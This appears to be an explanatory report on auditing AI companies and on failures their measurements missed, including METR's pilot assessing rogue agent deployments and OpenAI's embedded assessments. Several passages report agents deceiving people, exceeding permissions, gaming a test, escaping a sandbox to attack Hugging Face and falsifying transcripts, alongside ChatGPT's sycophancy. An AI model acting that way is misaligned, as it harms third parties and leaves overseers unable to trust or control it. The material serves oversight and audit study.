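Suppose an auditor asks the pharmacy for every complaint about its chatbot's advice and receives 40. At the lowest level, the auditor might analyse only those 40. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would search the complaints system directly and ask the staff who answer the phones whether all complaints go into it. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that there is no second complaints system, which is much harder because no single document can prove that.

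Higher levels therefore require more access to the company's internal documents, staff and systems. The proposal also lists records of how the company allocates its computing power, which could help an auditor notice activity that nobody mentioned, because a large training run missing from the documents would still have used processors.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The proposal suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A summary protects secrets well, but the auditor has to rely on it and can't recover anything it leaves out.

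Auditors also need to be independent of the company. The proposal calls for them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also suggests a body to audit the auditors. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. All three organisations do this kind of work and would probably do more of it if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look closely at how the first inside audits went, though it doesn't make the proposal's arguments wrong.

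### METR's pilot at four AI companies

The broadest of these so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

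METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

In the report, METR assesses whether agents could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* explains that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

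The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess agents' motives, METR drew on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

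METR also treated some absences of evidence as informative. How much weight they deserve depends on how likely a company was to notice an incident and tell METR about it. Suppose METR thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a serious incident had occurred at a company. If the company would have noticed and reported it 60 per cent of the time, hearing nothing reduces that chance to about 9 per cent. If it would have done so 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent. An auditor with inside access can judge which rate is more realistic by examining the company's monitors, which an outsider can't do.

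The most useful inside information may have concerned the models' reasoning. METR learned enough about how the models were built to conclude that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. Together, these points made it likely that people or programs reading the reasoning would notice a complicated plan. METR could compare the first point with how the models performed without written reasoning, but it had to rely more on the companies' word for the second.

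METR's March finding is weak evidence about the agents that these companies were using in December. METR expected that within months agents would be able to start substantially more robust rogue deployments, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which writes out less of its reasoning.

### The terms METR accepted

METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after their comments. But METR describes several terms and decisions that limited what readers could learn.

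Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could have left the pilot without METR announcing it. Such withdrawals could make a set of published audits look too favourable. Suppose ten companies join, three have serious faults and two of those three withdraw. Readers would then see one company in eight with a serious fault, and would not know that two had withdrawn.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. The report leaves out some interesting supporting details without notice.

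Finally, METR depends on good relations with the companies, and says that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not defend well and that had little bearing on its main assessment. A careful writer might leave out any weak claim, but if an auditor leaves out only the unflattering ones, its report will be more favourable than the evidence supports. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many claims were left out.

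METR stands by its conclusions, and they are easier to weigh because it has been open about the terms. None of the four companies would welcome the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, so these pressures are unlikely to have produced it. The greater concern is that they may have affected what the report leaves out, such as whether one company's safeguards were much worse than the others'.

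### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined in more depth how much AI was speeding up one company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

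AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the judgement concerned capabilities on well-specified tasks and came from most, but not all, of the METR staff involved, which AP also omitted.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their work. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports a doubling. This matters more than usual because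 METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Inside access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

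In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was a fair summary of its best estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. Nobody who had read only the public report could have reached METR's second conclusion with much confidence.

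### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the company, usually on its premises and using its computers. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies committed to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September. That month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended that the assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

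OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of most of them:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions from during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
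| Goodfire, which develops tools for reading models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |

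Goodfire's work and METR's differ in purpose as well as subject. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and has a preliminary agreement to also assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team plans to examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Apollo intends to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request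 redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For instance, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in March, Apollo would need the monitor's records or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is a reasonable safeguard against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

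Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

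That disclosure matters because Transluce will see only selected tests. If OpenAI has 50 alignment tests and shows Transluce the ten it has most confidence in, even a careful review of those ten could make the other 40 seem much better than they are. This could happen unintentionally, since staff might choose the tests with the best documentation. A record of refused requests would at least show whether Transluce had asked to see others.

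Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its public findings will therefore cover only released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board may learn more than the public about unreleased models. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

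Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

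OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. But an auditor has to know whom to ask for, and staff with bad news may be reluctant to share it when the company will hear about the conversation.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo said that its access was much narrower than it had expected. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried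 to influence the decision during talks. As of 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Apollo will get more access later. Meinke said the limit applied to the whole assessment, while Chen referred to initial access. The November announcement did divide Apollo's work into two stages, but the first stage was supposed to include access to selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, as well as monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo's access falls short of what was announced even for the first stage.

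The restriction would also limit what Apollo could conclude. Evidence from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded the model for undermining its developers, but Apollo could learn little from it about other models or about internal use, where the model has different tools and tasks. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale called the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

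The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. An auditor without that right might have had to choose between resigning and publishing a report on only what it could see. Complaining in public is also risky for Apollo, because OpenAI decides whether to invite it back.

### Audits required by law

A law can require a company to hold an audit, but the company still has a choice if it can decide whether the law applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. If the tool selects 30 per cent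 of women and 40 per cent of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

*Null Compliance*, a study of the law's early results, reports that a team led by Lucas Wright searched the websites of 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that it doesn't need an audit because its recruiters give other factors at least as much weight as the tool's score, and outsiders can't see how the recruiters weigh it.

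Because employers have this discretion, a missing audit is very weak evidence that an employer doesn't use software to rank applicants. Suppose that 100 of 200 employers use it. If the law clearly covered all 100 and 90 complied, 110 employers would have no audit on their websites, and only 10 of those (9 per cent) would use the software. A missing audit would then be good evidence that an employer didn't use it. But if employers decide for themselves and only 10 post an audit, 190 have none, and 90 of those (47 per cent) use the software. That is close to the 50 per cent an applicant would have assumed without checking.

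Published audits may also be skewed towards favourable results, because an employer that dislikes its audit's result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it and leave the audit unpublished.

Government enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of the law. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The difference probably reflects how thoroughly each agency looked and how it interpreted what it found.

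California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure rather than audits. The largest AI developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers.

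Anyone can check whether a company has published a plan, and records or witnesses could show whether it ran the tests it described. A statement that the risk is low is much harder to check, because it depends on judgements about evidence that the company holds. For example, METR could judge how informative Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was only because it had the private report, and SB 53 does not entitle an outside auditor to see such a document.

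### Whether findings change what companies do

An audit can be accurate and still make no difference. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. Local Law 144 has a similar weakness, since it doesn't require an employer to act on a low impact ratio.

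Some evidence suggests that audits change what companies write. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which included Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for planned changes to the report, which it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. These changes responded to METR's criticism, so the audit clearly had an effect on the report, though a better argument that a model is safe does not make the model safer.

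Audits' effects on a company's actions are harder to establish. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before researchers could use newly trained frontier models. The report came a month after METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But the audit may not have prompted these steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for the industry to slow down in September, and the company had the underlying data before METR did.

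Publication rules can also hide an audit's effects. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an assessor found that a monitor missed a tenth of agent activity, and the company extended the monitor's coverage before the report appeared, readers might conclude that little had been wrong, when in fact the audit had prompted the fix. To show the audit's effect, the report would need to give the monitor's coverage both at the time of the finding and at publication.

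If a company fixed a gap after an audit, that would not prove the audit caused the improvement, since the company might have found the gap anyway. A fairer test would be to audit several companies or departments at different times, in random order, and compare those already audited with those still waiting. Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, comparing departments within a company is more realistic.

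### Faults between audited parts

Most deployed systems combine products from several companies. The pharmacy's chatbot might use one company's model, another's safety filter and a third's database of medicines. Even if the audit of each supplier were correct, the chatbot could still be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against judging a company by its models alone for much the same reason.

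Suppose the developer finds that the model gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of medical questions, and the filter's supplier finds that the filter misses 5 per cent of unsafe answers. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that customers will receive unsafe answers to 0.1 per cent of their medical questions. But the supplier tested the filter on unsafe answers from other models. If this model's unsafe answers sound unusually calm and professional, the filter might miss 60 per cent of them, and customers would receive unsafe answers to 1.2 per cent of their medical questions.

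Both audits in this example are accurate, but neither measured how often the filter misses this model's unsafe answers, which is what the pharmacy needs to know. From the developer's 2 per cent alone, the rate at which unsafe answers reach customers could be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The filter's test on other models can narrow that range only on the assumption that their unsafe answers are like this model's. Testing the model and filter together would measure the rate directly.

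Other faults arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose the database lists the correct daily amount of a medicine for a child, and the model reads the number as the amount per dose. If the child takes four doses a day, the chatbot will recommend four times the right amount. An auditor who compared the database with a medical reference would find no error, and neither would an auditor who gave the model clearly labelled doses and checked its arithmetic.

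Pooling data from different customers can also hide problems. Under certain conditions, New York's rules let an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data. Imagine two employers that use the same hiring tool with different settings, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
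| Second employer | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Both together | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |

The combined audit would show equal selection rates for men and women, although each employer selects one sex at half the rate of the other. The tool's supplier might not know about the settings, and each employer might assume that the supplier's audit covered how that employer used the tool.

An auditor could find many such faults by following real cases through the whole system, from the customer's question to the database, the model, the filter and the final answer. The auditor would need a common identifier for each case and permission from every company involved. Even a generous agreement with the model's developer would not give access to the pharmacy's instructions or the filter's logs. The pharmacy is best placed to ask for all these records, but it would have to do so when it signs its contracts, before it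 knows which ones it will need.

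## Failures that the measurements missed or caught late

Sometimes a fault that an operator's measurements missed becomes too obvious to ignore. Once the operator knows what was wrong, it can compare the fault with what each test, alert and complaint indicated at the time. Several AI companies have published accounts of this kind since 2025.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

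The measurements before release had mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's stored questions about mathematics, programming and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other people's. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test that counted towards release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

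A larger A/B test would not have helped. It would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the new version, but flattery was probably one of the reasons they liked it. If 55 per cent of users preferred the new version, for example, the margin of error would fall from about 3 points with 1,000 users to 0.3 points with 100,000.

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because user approval influenced both the training and the A/B test, flattery could raise both the model's reward and its test result.

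The fault became clear once everyone had the update. OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. (It added tests built from real conversations later.) This response is sensible, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have doubts about good updates. Acting on those doubts would delay little useful work if they arose for one good update in 20, but a great deal if they arose for half.

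### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the cause was three separate faults in the software and machines that serve the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer conversations.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
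- A change to the code that picks each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular kind of chip. The software then sometimes discarded the most likely word.

The compiler fault had existed for months. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide the fault. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the cause.

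Users' complaints were the main sign that something was wrong, but in early August Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The faults affected different models on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Routing was also "sticky", meaning a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

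Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the finished work may miss it. Another is that the routing fault initially affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. If the model normally passed 80 per cent of its tests and misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less likely to pass, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.16 points. Reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 240,000 tests.

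On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made the routing fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The same calculation gives a fall of 3.2 points, which about 600 tests could detect, but only if they followed the same route as customers' requests. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

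Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The rules protect people who discuss private matters with Claude, but they also leave engineers more dependent on user complaints.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also planned tools for investigating feedback while preserving privacy. Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change in Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, and the number of Sonnet 4 answers affected, if any, remains unknown.

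### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in the spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its programming agent to three more changes. The dates show how long all six problems lasted:

| Problem | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 16 September, later on Amazon's cloud service | 30 to 42 days, longer on Amazon's service |
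| Stray characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Likely words discarded | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The switch to less reasoning was more a misjudgment of users' preferences than a failure of measurement. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that less reasoning made Claude Code slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic misjudged whether users would prefer capability or speed, and corrected that judgment after they complained.

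The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once to save cost. Instead, it did so at every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how reasoning appeared on screen, which hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

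Anthropic's instruction to write less was much like the edit at the imaginary pharmacy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

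All three changes were outside the model and did not affect Anthropic's API, so tests sent directly to the model would have found nothing wrong. The company has since committed to having more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to running a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the tool's system prompt.

Anthropic also checked whether an AI code reviewer could have caught the deletion fault. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew that the changes it gave the reviewer were faulty. To judge how useful the reviewer would be in practice, we would also need to know how many correct changes it flags.

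### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software, and were looking for ways to cheat. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

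OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening.

It had received warnings, though. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that agents in training had begun leaving such messages in May, and that an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. Later signals were stronger:

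| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert about activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the shared service failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and added restrictions; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
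| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the link |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate important security signals from routine ones, flagged the compromise. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but they could not tell which model had carried out the attack or who was running that model.

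Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done but not where the agents came from, while OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but had not recognised the attack in them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation also found the address of OpenAI's shared service. The companies took nine days from the start of the breach to connect their records.

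OpenAI had mainly monitored models' written reasoning when its staff used coding agents. It has since extended this monitoring to more of its training and testing. It says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this attack in detail, and the monitors may not work as well against a different one.

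Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, they received one, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. Another of OpenAI's changes addresses this more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR, which had assessed its internal agents earlier in the year, to examine the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

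From these, the investigators worked out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show how the attack happened, but not what share of the agents on the board took part, because it leaves out many that did not. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR wrote that the broader data greatly strengthened its report.

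Having two records also let METR check how complete the transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample this small, finding 92 of the messages, for example, would be compatible with true coverage of about 85 to 96 per cent. The check also can't detect communication that took place elsewhere, though METR's searches suggested there was relatively little.

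OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had already worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to produce the required answers. But they mistakenly believed that the grader would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. If METR is right, hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the agents' motive.

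According to both accounts, impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the test's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### What the investigation left open

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR examined came from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards agents had used in training since May and their further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR also agreed to answer only seven questions, which did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had developed in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned changes were adequate. METR's report therefore does not independently support OpenAI's claim about its new monitors.

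The investigators could not run the research model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. For example, the investigators could have run the same test with and without the impossible tasks and compared how often the model tried to break out. Instead, they had to infer causes from what the agents had written.

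Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and people could check only some of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, a reader failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second reader to review the case, and that reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. METR found no specific sign that its readers had lied but was not confident that it would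 have noticed. Using more copies of the same model would reduce random mistakes but not a bias the copies share. A model from another developer would have been a better check, though it might share some of the bias.

The agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsification was on a small scale as far as METR could tell, but METR could not rule out better-hidden cases.

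OpenAI could redact non-public information, as in METR's company-wide pilot. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where disclosed in the report. It also acknowledged that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. The investigation is still much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone would have been, because METR used the original transcripts and reached its own conclusion about the agents' motive.

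### Crash counts that depend on the car

A regulator might hope to learn more from many incidents than from a few, and the United States has collected reports of automated-driving crashes since 2021. Under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, named companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers both self-driving vehicles and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive.

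A company has to report a crash only after learning of it. Some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer almost immediately, but others send little, and the manufacturer may hear of a crash weeks later from the owner, or never. NHTSA warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more, and cautions against assuming the reports are statistically representative.

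Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system only weeks after they happened. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, it learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators called. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, examined both crashes. NTSB (2026) notes that Ford's vehicles transmitted some data, but not direct evidence of a crash such as an airbag deployment. It also criticised the lack of federal requirements for data recording and found that manufacturers were not adequately aware of crashes.

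NHTSA does not adjust the counts for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel. Doing so would help, but it would not be enough, as an invented example shows:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 200 million | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting rules | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the maker learns about | 90% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 30 |
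| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Maker B's system crashes twice as often per mile as Maker A's, but A's looks worse even after the regulator adjusts for distance. To correct the comparison, the regulator would need to know what share of its system's crashes each maker learns about. It could estimate this by checking a sample of police or insurance records for unreported crashes, although those records may not show whether the system was on.

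Consumer Reports points out that the current rule lets a manufacturer avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, even if it collects other data to improve its product. It proposes that any company technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to identify and report crashes. It also objects to the redaction of crash descriptions, which companies can request on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

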